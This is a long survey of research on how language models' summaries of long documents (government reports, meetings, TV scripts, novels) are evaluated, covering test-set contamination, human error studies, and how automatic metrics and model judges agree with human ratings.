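In March 2026, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, compared the two approaches directly. They chose 25 well-known works that are out of copyright, from *A Doll's House*, with fewer than 30,000 words, to *The Count of Monte Cristo*, with almost half a million. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, wrote the summaries:

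1. For the memory version, the model received the title and author and wrote a detailed plot summary. It did this five times for each work.
2. For the full-text version, it received the whole work without the title or author, and an instruction not to use anything it already knew. It again wrote five summaries.
3. A judge compared each memory summary with each full-text summary, which made 25 pairs, and decided which was more complete. Both models acted as judges of their own summaries and of the other model's.
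4. Each pair counted 1 if the memory summary won, −1 if the full-text summary won and 0 for a tie. The total for a work could therefore range from −25 to 25.

Averaged over the 25 works, full-text summaries won with every combination of writer and judge. Many works scored below −20, meaning the full-text summary won at least 21 of the 25 comparisons. The result also held when Fu and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's wording more varied, from 0.4 to 0.9.

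For a few works, summaries written from memory were better than those written from the full text, which gives a positive score. *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* scored between 19 and 25 with Gemini as the writer, but between −3 and −25 with GPT-4.1. *Ulysses* had positive scores in most combinations, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble following the unusual structure of *Ulysses* and lose track of events in the middle of a very long novel, problems that a summary from memory avoids.

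For *The Divine Comedy*, the summary written from memory scored higher partly because the one written from the full text was unfinished. When Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries, they found that several of Gemini's full-text versions were incomplete, although the model had not reached its output limit. Gemini tended to summarise a work chapter by chapter, and *The Divine Comedy* has a great many chapters.

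The judges were asked which summary was more complete, not which was more accurate, and they did not have the book, so an invented subplot could count in a summary's favour. The published instruction also puts the memory summary first, which would help it with a judge that tends to prefer the first text. Such a preference is one possible reason why GPT-4.1 judged memory summaries more favourably than Gemini did, whichever model had written them.

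A model given the full text can also draw on memory. It can recognise *Hamlet* from the first scene, and an instruction to ignore what it knows may have little effect. The experiment therefore measures how much the text adds to what the model remembers. For most of these works the text added a lot, which is evidence that the models used it, even though they could have written a passable summary without it.

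Government documents are also public, so a model may know some of their content. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-text benchmark that includes policy documents, tested this with questions rather than summaries. Accuracy fell from 73% with the documents to 31% without them. Without the document, a model could still give 2030 as the target year for reducing malaria, but it said there were "many" obstacles when the document named two. GovReport's reference summaries are full of specific details like these, so general knowledge should help less on GovReport than with a famous novel, unless the model has seen the report itself.

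### New test sets, changed names and new books

The most obvious remedy for contamination is a test set that nobody has used before. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) organised *CreativeSumm*, a competition for summarising books, films and television. They collected 459 new examples for SummScreenFD, 679 for the soap operas and 216 for film scripts. Teams had 12 weeks to sign up and train their models before they received the test documents, then one week to submit summaries. The book chapters, which combined BookSum with an earlier dataset, kept their original test split, so the competition did not address contamination there.

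The best of the three SummScreenFD entries scored 28.6 on ROUGE-1. LED with 16,384 tokens scored 15.1, compared with 24.2 on the old test set in *SCROLLS*. This drop is not good evidence that the old test was too easy or contaminated, because LED's summaries averaged 192 words, about twice the length of a typical recap, and Agarwal and colleagues used different ROUGE software. The best entry's summaries averaged 86 words.

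Models trained after 2022 may have seen the new test set's transcripts and recaps, especially if these were already online when Agarwal and colleagues collected them. Models could also still use the copied-recap shortcut on new episodes of old shows, since the characters and the usual kind of plot stay the same.

Another remedy is to change the characters' names, as in the novels in *HELMET*. For *∞Bench* (2024), a suite of tasks with very long inputs, annotators replaced the most prominent names in each novel and its summary, such as those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. *Beyond Math* (2024), which tests reasoning about stories, distinguishes several ways of doing this. "Sheldon" and "Amy" can become "Andrew" and "Sally", placeholders such as "P0" and "P1", or names from a different culture. The first option keeps the text natural but leaves it closest to the original.

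*MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names and numbers in documents and asked questions that require reasoning. All nine models did significantly worse than on the original documents when the replacement changed the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. The models therefore probably earned part of their score on the original documents from memory, though altered documents may also be harder to follow.

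Renaming a novel's characters does not hide its plot. A model can still recognise a story about a captain hunting the white whale that took his leg, recall the ending, and use the new names from the text. Replacing more of the details would make recognition harder, but it could also introduce contradictions that were not in the original.

Recently published books, such as the 100 that Chang and colleagues used, avoid this problem, at least for models trained before the books came out. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude 2 and Llama 2 might still have trained on some of them. The books also lack published summaries, which ROUGE would need as references.

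Copyright prevents Chang and colleagues from sharing their books, and they advise other researchers to collect new ones anyway, since later models may have trained on the originals. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) addresses this by changing the names in its test set and promising to release code for processing newly published books. But if every group collects its own books, one paper may report higher scores than another only because its books were easier to summarise.

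## What human readers find in the summaries

A recap copied from another episode can score higher on ROUGE than a newly written one, but anyone who has seen the episode being summarised will notice that the copied recap describes the wrong events. The researchers who built the four datasets therefore also had people judge some of the summaries from their first models. Each group asked different questions, so figures for different datasets are not directly comparable.

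### GovReport

Huang and colleagues chose 50 GovReport documents whose reference summaries have GAO's labelled parts, such as findings and recommendations, along with 50 PubMed papers. Two fluent English speakers, who had already labelled tens of thousands of sentences for similar tasks, read the summaries that three models wrote. They checked every sentence for three kinds of error, shown here with invented examples:

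- **Hallucination.** The sentence contains something that is not in the source, such as a made-up cost.
- **Deletion.** The sentence leaves out a crucial name, event or clause. "The agency will close the office if Congress agrees" becomes "The agency will close the office".
- **False concatenation.** The sentence wrongly joins parts of different sentences. If Texas met a deadline and Iowa received an extension, the summary gives the extension to Texas.

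An error counted if either rater found it. The raters also scored each summary from 1 to 5 on how well it covered the important information in the reference.

| Dataset | Maximum input in tokens | Informativeness | Hallucination | Deletion | False concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 1,024 | 3.29 | 15.2% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| GovReport | 5,120 | 3.32 | 11.0% | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| GovReport | 10,240 | 3.53 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
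| PubMed | 1,024 | 3.27 | 20.1% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| PubMed | 5,120 | 3.94 | 4.8% | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| PubMed | 10,240 | 4.18 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 9.1% |

On GovReport, the share of sentences with invented content had already fallen to 11.0% with 5,120 tokens of input, while most of the gain in informativeness came with longer inputs. If the models' summaries were as long as the GovReport references, about 18 sentences, the 1,024-token model invented something in almost three sentences per summary and the 10,240-token model in about two. The model with the shortest input was especially prone to making up numbers.

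Giving a model more of the report hardly changed false concatenation on GovReport, the error of combining facts wrongly. The improvement on PubMed was much larger, probably because a paper's results and conclusions come late, and a model whose input was cut off before them had to generate the study's findings without a source.

The two raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.53 and 0.60 on the four measures (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance). Other raters might well have reported somewhat different error rates.

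### QMSum

Zhong and colleagues gave 100 generated meeting summaries to ten graduate students. Two students read each summary and agreed on whether it was consistent with the meeting and whether it was related to the query. They found factual inconsistencies in 74 summaries and judged 31 to be unrelated to the query.

The 74% is a share of summaries and the 11.5% for GovReport is a share of sentences, so they are not directly comparable. If each sentence in an 18-sentence summary had an independent 11.5% chance of containing invented content, 89% of such summaries would contain some. Errors probably cluster in the worst summaries, so the true share would be lower, but most long summaries can still contain a mistake even when the error rate per sentence is low.

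Zhong and colleagues had people rate the difficulty of the queries. The raters found information about exchanges between several people easiest to locate, and summaries of a whole meeting or topic easiest to organise. The researchers suggest that people repeat themselves in discussion, which makes the main points easy to find, and that a summary of a whole meeting can follow the meeting's order. However, the raters had the relevant passages in front of them, so their ratings understate the difficulty for a model that has to search more than 500 turns to find those passages.

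### BookSum and SummScreen

For BookSum, hired raters scored summaries by fine-tuned versions of BART, T5 and PEGASUS, a model pre-trained for summarisation. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores across the three models.

| Source | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 4.14 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 3.93 |
| Chapter | 4.09 | 3.98 | – | – |
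| Book | 3.89 | 3.86 | – | – |

Fluency and coherence fell as the sources got longer. The raters did not score the relevance or factuality of chapter and book summaries, because they would have had to read the sources first.

The coherence scores also seem too high. Each book summary was a series of separately written paragraph summaries with nothing to connect them. A score of 3.86 suggests that raters paid more attention to whether neighbouring sentences read well than to whether the whole summary made sense as a story.

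SummScreen's creators rated the summaries themselves, scoring 120 items on each of two questions, one about matching actions and one about matching characters. The best of the three methods they compared, the hybrid model with oracle lines, averaged only 2.4 out of 5 on both. If the items were split equally among the methods, each average comes from 40 items and has a standard error of about 0.16, so the oracle version's 0.1 lead on actions over the hybrid with predicted lines could easily be due to chance.

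These ratings do not measure faithfulness, since a true statement about the episode earned no credit if the reference summary left it out. The raters may also have been biased, since they were judging a system they had built.

Checks of this kind can still be very small. *Integrating Video and Text* (2025) summarises television using both transcripts and video. A single annotator validated parts of the method on four soap opera episodes from SummScreen3D, a version of SummScreen with video. The paper's justification for this sample size is that each episode contains many facts and clips to judge. But facts from the same episode are not independent, and one annotator's judgements don't show whether a second would agree.

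### Judging a summary clause by clause

Researchers rarely had people rate long summaries, even when the summaries were the main result. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used datasets with summaries of at least 150 words, including GovReport, BookSum and SummScreen. In 101 papers, nobody had rated any summaries, and in another 17, people had rated only short ones. Of the remaining 44, only 12 reported how well their raters agreed, and two released the raw ratings.

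Krishna and colleagues then compared two ways of judging faithfulness on the same 120 summaries, which covered science fiction stories from SQuALITY and biomedical papers from PubMed. In the usual method, three raters each gave the whole summary one score. In the other, three raters decided for each clause whether the source supported it, and the score was:

faithfulness = supported clauses / all clauses

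A summary with 17 supported clauses out of 20 would score 85%. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters fell from 14.0 when they scored whole summaries to 7.8 when they judged clauses, and from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories alone. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but judging clauses gave more precise scores from the same number of summaries.

Judging a summary clause by clause takes longer, so Krishna and colleagues tested two ways to save time. The first was to judge only a random half of each summary's clauses. This ranked the summaries in a similar order to judging every clause, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. However, the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

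The second was to highlight the source sentences that seemed to match each clause. This made almost no difference. When Krishna and colleagues planted errors in human summaries, raters judged clauses correctly 92% of the time with automatic highlights and 93% without. The median time per clause was 48 seconds with highlights and 41 without. Highlights did speed up the first five clauses, but after that raters knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves.

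The highlights were least useful when a clause was wrong, because no single sentence could show that it was wrong and the rater had to search the rest of the text. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend that raters read the entire source. That is realistic for a story of about 5,000 words, but a BookSum book is more than 20 times as long.

### Hiring people who have read the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, got around the reading problem by recruiting people who had already read a recent book for pleasure:

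1. They hired 14 native English speakers and bought 26 books, published in 2023 or 2024, that these readers said they had read. The books averaged 121,000 tokens.
2. Five models summarised each book in parts and merged the results.
3. GPT-4 split each summary into single claims that a reader could understand without the rest of the summary.
4. A reader of the book marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and explained why. The reader could look things up in the text and also commented on the summary as a whole.

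Checking all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The whole project covered 3,158 claims in 130 summaries and cost $5,200. Because the books were new, their plots were less likely to be in the models' training data.

The omission and chronology columns in the table show how many summaries drew each criticism in the readers' general comments.

| Model | Tokens per part | Faithful claims | Omissions | Errors of chronology |
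|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

A summary by Claude 3 Opus had about 23 claims, and the reader did not fully accept two of them. A summary by Mixtral had about 28, and the reader did not fully accept about nine. Only five summaries were faithful in every claim. The models date from early 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

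GPT-4 Turbo processed almost 50 times as much text at once as GPT-4, but the share of faithful claims in its summaries was nearly the same. It made fewer chronological errors, as one would expect when a model processes more of the story at once, but more of its summaries left out something important. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of input length. The omission figures are also minimums, since a reader might notice a gap and not mention it.

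Reading a whole book at once led some models to give too much weight to the ending, which happened in at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Pages after the story, such as the author's biography, sometimes misled the other four models, which mixed real people's names with those of the characters.

### The kinds of false claim

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. The examples in the table come from their readers' comments.

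| Subject of the claim | Share | What a summary claimed | What the reader objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business | His father bribes people to get Roman his dream job |
| An event | 31.5% | Athena's mother confronts June about a manuscript | She never confronts June |
| Cause and effect | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly |
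| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The story jumps between times and viewpoints | It is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | June admires Athena | Nothing in the book shows this |

Most of these claims are plausible and use the right names, so someone who had not read the book would have little reason to doubt them. The book directly contradicted 36.8% of them, but rejecting another 50.2% required indirect reasoning. For example, to reject the claim that Athena's mother confronts June, a reader has to know that no such scene occurs anywhere in the novel. A further 7.2% depended on interpretation, and a different reader might have accepted them.

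Summaries of conversations can also attribute statements to the wrong speaker, put turns in the wrong order, or omit turns or whole conversations. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) provides a framework for labelling errors like these in summaries of chats between one person and an AI assistant. Attribution should be harder in QMSum, where meetings have nine speakers on average.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

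The largest recent study, by Liu and colleagues, covers 1,820 source documents and five models available between March and May 2026. For each document, three crowd raters saw the source, a human summary and the five models' summaries in random order, without knowing who or what wrote them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed the entry test, which required their scores to closely follow experts' scores.

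Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. The score gaps look much smaller than the gaps in the rankings because a ranking counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The human summaries were shorter relative to their sources, so length does not explain their higher informativeness scores.

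CNNSum, the closest of the five datasets to BookSum, pairs Chinese web novels with synopses by human editors. On a sample of 24 novels, the editors' synopses scored 0.40 points higher than the average model's on informativeness and 0.34 higher on faithfulness, but 0.10 lower on coherence. The models might have seen these synopses in training, so Liu and colleagues had other people write new ones without AI, in at most two hours each. The human lead grew slightly, to 0.45 on informativeness and 0.38 on faithfulness.

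Better instructions narrowed the gap only a little. In a sample of 120 sources, raters preferred the human summary for faithfulness 68% of the time. That share fell to 65% when the models first listed the main claims and their evidence, and to 64% when they checked and revised a draft.

The gap between human and model summaries may widen with longer sources, although the evidence comes from models acting as judges. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles about them, human summaries scored 0.18 points higher on informativeness for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 points higher for the longest third. Their lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57 points.

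SciNews also shows that scoring summaries only against their source can penalise useful additions. When fact-checking programs could consult only the research paper, human summaries scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. Science writers often add true background that is not in the paper, and the human summaries' disadvantage disappeared once the programs could check claims on the web. On the other four datasets, including the novels, human summaries led by about 0.06 even when the programs could consult only the source.

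The study's main weakness for judging very long summaries is that crowd raters had to know each novel well enough to check six summaries of it. Kim and colleagues had avoided this problem by hiring people who had already read the books. The study's five datasets also include no meetings or television scripts.

Medical specialists reached a similar verdict on somewhat older models, but by a narrower margin. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), they compared an expert's summary of the research on a question with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They preferred the expert's summary in 52% of 50 responses and recognised it in 64%. Guessing among the four summaries would give 25%.

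The nearest recent evidence on meeting summaries is a small check in *MSRS* (2025), which tests whether models can find and combine information from several documents. Two annotators labelled the errors in 20 meeting summaries by GPT-4o and 20 story summaries by DeepSeek-V3. Both models had received the relevant documents directly.

| Error | Meetings, GPT-4o | Stories, DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
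| Many minor details missing | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Many major details missing | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Invented content | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Serious misunderstanding of the query | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Too general or vague | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Omission was the most common problem. The same was true in readers' comments on two of the five models that summarised books in 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo). GPT-4o's rate of two serious misunderstandings in 20 is better than the 31 irrelevant summaries in 100 that Zhong and colleagues found in 2021, but GPT-4o did not have to search for the relevant documents.

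Summaries also still contain subtler errors. Liu and colleagues list changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order, and say such errors are common in claims that require reasoning or combine several facts. Readers had already found wrong causes and wrong chronology in book summaries in 2024. Liu and colleagues do not count these errors separately, so it is unclear how much rarer they have become.

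## Whether automatic scores agree with human readers

Kim and colleagues paid about $200 to have five summaries of one book checked against its text. Few researchers can afford that for every new model, so most papers report only automatic scores. An automatic score is useful if it ranks summaries roughly as careful readers would. To test this, researchers have people rate a set of summaries, score the same summaries automatically, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

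### Measuring agreement

Pearson's r shows how close the points lie to a straight line on a plot of human ratings against automatic scores. For ratings *x* and scores *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Kendall's tau uses only the order. For every pair of summaries or systems, it asks whether the people and the program agree on which is better:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

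Both measures run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Tau-b, a common variant of Kendall's tau, adjusts for ties. The table gives an invented example.

| System | Human rating | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 31 |
| B | 70 | 34 |
| C | 60 | 27 |
| D | 50 | 28 |

The four systems form six pairs. The program reverses A and B, and C and D, but agrees with the people on the other four pairs, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Pearson's r is 0.65 because the program gives the two better systems clearly higher scores than the two worse ones. So a tau and an r of the same size do not mean the same degree of agreement.

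The measured agreement also depends on whether researchers compare scores for single summaries or each system's average score. Averaging evens out scoring mistakes on single summaries, but it leaves only one data point per system.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) tests a question-based score called QAGS on news. It compares the score with human judgements one summary at a time, with three people judging each summary. XSum articles lack their original opening sentence, and summaries often contained facts that appeared only in that sentence. Neither people nor the program could tell these facts from errors, so the researchers put the sentence back before the judging.

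### Shared words and false statements

ROUGE rewards shared wording, so a false sentence can outscore a true paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The programme cut hospital waiting times by half." The false sentence "The programme increased hospital waiting times by half" would score higher than the accurate paraphrase "Patients now wait half as long for treatment," because it shares more words with the reference.

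| Model's sentence | Agrees with the reference | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the scheme, hospital patients waited half as long. | Yes | 35.3 | 0 |
| The programme cut hospital staff numbers by half. | No | 75.0 | 57.1 |

The false sentence scores 40 points higher on ROUGE-1 because it keeps six of the reference's eight words. Paraphrase is especially common in BookSum, where even study guides that agree on the plot share little wording.

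ROUGE is also less sensitive to single errors in longer summaries. If a summary and its reference each have 550 words, as in GovReport, replacing one matching word with a wrong one lowers ROUGE-1 by less than 0.2 points, whether the word replaced is "the" or a death toll.

Even so, ROUGE carries some information about long summaries. In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) had three people rate 204 summaries of GovReport reports and 204 of arXiv papers. Twelve versions of BART and PEGASUS generated the summaries. Half the versions received the opening of the document, and the other half received sentences that a program had selected using the reference summary. Within each half, the input was limited to about 1,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

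Koh and colleagues' raters scored relevance as the percentage of the reference's main ideas that a summary contained, and factual consistency as the percentage of the summary's sentences without an error. Of the metrics tested, ROUGE agreed best with the relevance ratings, partly because ROUGE and the raters both compared the summary with the reference.

The model versions that read selected sentences had higher ROUGE and relevance scores but often made more factual errors. Koh and colleagues suggest that sentences taken out of context are harder for a model to connect correctly. When BART read the openings of government reports, each additional 1,000 tokens raised relevance by about 3 percentage points but did not significantly change factual consistency.

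### Questions and word vectors

In the GovReport paper, Huang and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness with fill-in-the-blank questions. They called the score APES-src, after an earlier score called APES. It works as follows:

1. A program blanks out names, events, dates and numbers in the reference summary. Each blank becomes a question.
2. A question-answering model fills the blank by reading the summary under test.
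3. The same model fills the blank again by reading sentences from the source, which the program has chosen for their overlap with the reference.
4. The program calculates how many words the two answers share.

APES compares the answer from the summary with the wording of the reference. For the question "Diabetes may worsen —— in patients", the reference had "death rate", but both the source and the model's summary gave "mortality". APES therefore marked a correct answer as wrong, while APES-src accepted it.

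Huang and colleagues then calculated Pearson's r between the scores and their raters' judgements. They also included FactCC, a model trained to predict whether a source supports a summary. A good score should correlate positively with informativeness and negatively with errors.

| Score | Informativeness, GovReport | Informativeness, PubMed | Errors, GovReport | Errors, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
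| FactCC | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| APES | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| APES-src | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.23 | −0.32 |

APES-src did best, but on GovReport a straight line accounts for only 4% of the variation (the square of r) for informativeness and 5% for errors. All the questions come from the reference, so a model loses no points for inventing something on a subject that the reference leaves out.

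BERTScore compares meanings rather than exact words, so it should be more reliable when a summary paraphrases. BookSum uses it alongside ROUGE and human ratings. The table gives the results for fine-tuned T5, with BERTScore on a scale from −1 to 1 and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Source | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Coherence, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 21.1 | 0.212 | 4.09 |
| Chapter | 36.6 | 0.152 | 4.01 |
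| Book | 39.9 | 0.074 | 3.91 |

In BookSum's results, ROUGE-1 almost doubled from paragraph summaries to book summaries, while BERTScore fell by two thirds. The two scores cannot both measure quality across these lengths, and perhaps neither does. Longer texts share more words by chance, which raises ROUGE. BookSum concludes that BERTScore might not suit long, highly abstractive summaries.

Scorers built on neural networks also had input limits. SummaQA, for example, writes questions about the source and checks how many a model can answer from the summary. It could not process a whole chapter or book, so BookSum applied it to one paragraph at a time and averaged the results. On whole books, the first three sentences of the novel scored 24.2 and T5's summary scored 15.1. Three opening sentences cannot cover a novel better than a full summary does, so the averaged score was not measuring coverage.

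### Rewording that changes the score

One property of a factual-consistency score can be tested without human ratings. If someone rewords a summary without changing its meaning, the score should stay the same. In November 2025, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied this test to six scores that need no reference summary. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways:

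- paraphrasing it
- simplifying its sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a narrower vocabulary
- shortening it
- rewriting statements as equivalent negations
- adding an unrelated sentence from the source

The summaries covered 260 examples from science fiction stories (6,131 tokens on average), 351 from European human rights judgments (10,840 tokens) and 100 from sets of computer science papers (14,652 tokens). Most of the scorers could not process sources this long, so for each summary sentence the program found the most similar sentences in the source and added the sentences next to them. It scored the summary sentence against each extract, kept the highest score, and averaged these scores over all sentences in the summary.

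The table shows four of the six scores on the legal summaries. SummaC-Conv estimates whether each summary sentence follows from sentences in the source, and the others are models trained to check or rate a text against its source.

| Score | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
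| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Negation caused the largest drops in score, but some of them may be justified. An automatic check found that 56% of the negated sentences contradicted the original legal summary, compared with 0.4% of the paraphrased ones. Mujahid and colleagues argue that the check flags sentences whose meaning is preserved in the summary as a whole. However, in an example they give from the science papers, negation changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations into a statement that they do not, and a good score should fall after an edit like that.

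The paraphrasing results are therefore better evidence of a fault in the metrics. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores both fell by more than a quarter, although paraphrasing had almost certainly preserved the meaning.

Adding two neighbouring sentences to each side of the extracts raised AlignScore's average for the unedited legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, a change twice as large as the drop from paraphrasing. In the story and legal summaries, sentences that resembled many parts of the source tended to score lower. Such sentences are often general statements, and a single extract may not contain enough evidence for them.

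### Model judges on government reports

A general-purpose language model can read a source and its summary together and rate the summary as a person would. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compared such judges with older scores on seven datasets. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Linkbricks. Each rated qualities such as accuracy and coverage from 1 to 5 and gave a short explanation. The researchers also combined the three judges' ratings by averaging, by majority vote and by having a fourth model, Phi-4, weigh their explanations.

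On summaries of 100 news articles, the majority vote reached a tau of 0.84 with human ratings of accuracy, and the best older score reached 0.65. For GovReport, Nguyen and colleagues reused Koh and colleagues' collection of 204 summaries, which cover 17 reports. The table includes BLANC, which measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in hidden words in the source. SummaC-CV appears to be another name for SummaC-Conv.

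| Scorer | Accuracy, tau | Coverage, tau |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| BLANC | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Linkbricks as judge | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Average of three judges | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 0.34 | 0.00 |

In the main comparison of judges, the best tau for coverage was 0.02, no better than chance. The paper's text contrasts this with 0.58 for BLANC, but its results list BLANC at 0.39 on GovReport. The 0.58 is SummaC-CV's score on GovReport and BLANC's score on arXiv papers. In a separate test, a Llama judge that apparently worked sentence by sentence reached 0.36 for coverage, so the low figures depend partly on the judging method.

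Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to documents averaging 27,000 words. Length is a doubtful explanation, because Linkbricks was given the same reports and beat every older score on accuracy. The reports were also probably much shorter than 27,000 words. The paper lists an average of 2,084 words for XSum articles, which actually have about 430. It lists 2,658 for GovReport summaries, which Koh and colleagues capped at 512 tokens. These figures look like character counts. At six characters per word, the reports would average about 4,600 words, a small part of Llama's context window.

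Different criteria are at least as likely a cause. The human raters measured how many of the reference's main ideas a summary contained. The judges did not see the reference, so they had to decide for themselves what was important in the report.

The sample is also small. All the GovReport values for the older scores are close to multiples of 1/66, and twelve systems form 66 pairs, so the correlations probably compare twelve system averages rather than 204 summaries. If so, reversing one pair would change tau by 0.03, and two unrelated rankings would have a tau of at least 0.45, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The twelve systems are all versions of BART and PEGASUS, so the test is weak evidence of how well a judge would rank summaries by current models.

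### The same summaries, scored with questions

In a second paper that April, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, scored the same 204 summaries in a different way. They again used Linkbricks and Llama 3.1 8B, but had them write and answer questions instead of giving marks:

- **Coverage.** The model writes 6 to 12 questions about the key information in the source and tries to answer them from the summary. If it can answer six out of ten, coverage is 60%.
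- **Consistency.** The model writes 4 to 10 questions and answers from the summary, then answers the questions again from the source. The score is the average similarity of the two answers, and a similarity of 0.6 or less counts as zero.

The next table sets the two papers side by side. The ranges cover three ways of comparing answers.

| Judge | Method | Accuracy or consistency, tau | Coverage, tau |
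|---|---|---|---|
| Linkbricks | Marks from 1 to 5 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| Linkbricks | Questions | 0.03 to 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Marks from 1 to 5 | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Questions | −0.33 to −0.06 | 0.24 |

With both models, questions worked better than marks for coverage but worse for accuracy. The scoring method is the main remaining difference that could explain this reversal. Sample size cannot explain it, since the reports, summaries and human ratings are the same, and neither can the choice of model, although the larger one did better at coverage when it used questions.

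Neither paper tests why the method matters, but there are plausible reasons. Writing questions makes the model decide which points are important before it sees the summary, and counting answers distinguishes summaries more finely than a five-point scale. For accuracy, a few questions can check only part of a summary several hundred words long, while a judge giving a mark can consider any error. Koh and colleagues' raters also counted unreadable sentences as errors, which questions about facts would often miss.

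The 0.52 for coverage is encouraging but may not be stable. On arXiv papers, Linkbricks reached a tau of 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.44 with 6 to 12, 0.39 with 9 to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. There is no obvious reason for agreement to fall and then rise, so chance could explain much of this variation.

Human evaluators found that 92% of the questions were about key information, but only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address. A summary could therefore omit an important finding and still get full marks.

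*LongSumEval* reports correlations with human ratings of up to 0.683 for consistency and 0.738 for coverage on long-document benchmarks, but the 0.683 comes from news articles and the 0.738 from patents, where it compares at most six systems. On GovReport, its correlations for consistency did not exceed 0.27, while QAEval, an older question-based score, reached 0.30.

### Finding errors in summaries of novels

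*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests judges on a simpler decision, whether a summary contains false information. Its 600 test summaries cover extracts from 29 Chinese novels and runs of consecutive chapters from BookSum. The extracts have about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, and half the summaries at each length contain errors.

Some of the errors occurred naturally in summaries by three language models, and other models classified the summaries as faulty or not. Models introduced the rest by rewriting human summaries to include a specific kind of mistake, such as a wrong number, a reversed cause or an invented event. Two people then checked 204 of the test summaries against the text, with an agreement of 0.90.

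A judge gives each summary a consistency score from 0 to 5, and a summary that scores 3 or more counts as faithful. The results use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries the judge catches and the share of faithful ones it accepts. A judge that catches 70% of faulty summaries and accepts 80% of faithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and guessing gives 0.50.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
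|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
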